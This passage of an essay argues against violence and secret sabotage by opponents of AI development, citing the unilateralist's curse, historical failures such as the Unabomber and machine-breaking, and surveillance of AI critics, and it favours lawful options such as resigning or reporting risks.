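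But the commandos were soldiers under the orders of governments at war. Defence of others also normally requires an immediate danger and no lawful alternative. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is and when it might happen. Opponents of rapid AI development can vote, strike, sue and campaign, and by late 2026 they were sometimes winning. The people an attack would hurt, such as engineers, guards and executives' families, aren't trying to kill anyone.

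The appeal to extreme stakes would also justify violence by the other side. Someone convinced that advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths could use the same reasoning to attack people campaigning for a pause. Nobody would be safer under a principle that lets each side attack the other whenever it feels sure enough.

Even someone who cares only about humanity's odds of survival should doubt that an attack would improve them. Suppose an attack had a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and a 90% chance of raising it by 0.02 points by discrediting the case for a pause. On average, it would raise the risk by 0.008 points. These numbers are invented, but any attacker would also be relying on guesses.

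A large movement makes such mistakes more likely. If 100 people each consider an attack, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. People can avoid it by deferring to a group's judgement before doing something drastic and irreversible. The groups that want a pause overwhelmingly reject violence, and even Stop AI warned the police about its expelled co-founder.

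Some advocates of a halt accept the use of force by governments. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. That policy would be extremely dangerous, but he proposed it for states, and he has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals. Most supporters of a pause want a limit that governments enforce on everyone. An attack by one person can't create such a limit, and it makes the people calling for one look like a threat.

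Violence has a poor record of slowing technology. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society, with no visible effect on technological progress. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, Parliament sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. If someone attacked one AI company, its rivals would keep working, and the company's weights and most of its knowledge would survive elsewhere.

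Peaceful critics would suffer for it as well, because further attacks would give officials a much better excuse to monitor them. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a document showing that police already search social media for posts against AI data centres. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Justice Department warned people to register with the government, or risk prosecution, if their public activities further a foreign power's goals. The warning named no particular protest, but Klippenstein links it to AI because President Trump had just blamed China for opposition to the technology.

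Employees may know about a danger that nobody outside the company can see, but secret sabotage could still make things worse. An employee who took the weights to keep them from the company would create another copy of a dangerous model, outside the company's security. One who secretly tampered with a model would leave safety researchers unable to trust their own tests. An armed group that seized a data centre would also have the model, and no courts or voters would restrain the group.

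An employee who fears a training run can refuse to work on it, resign as Rotblat did, or report the danger. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. But a report can stop a training run only if the person who receives it has the power to stop it.
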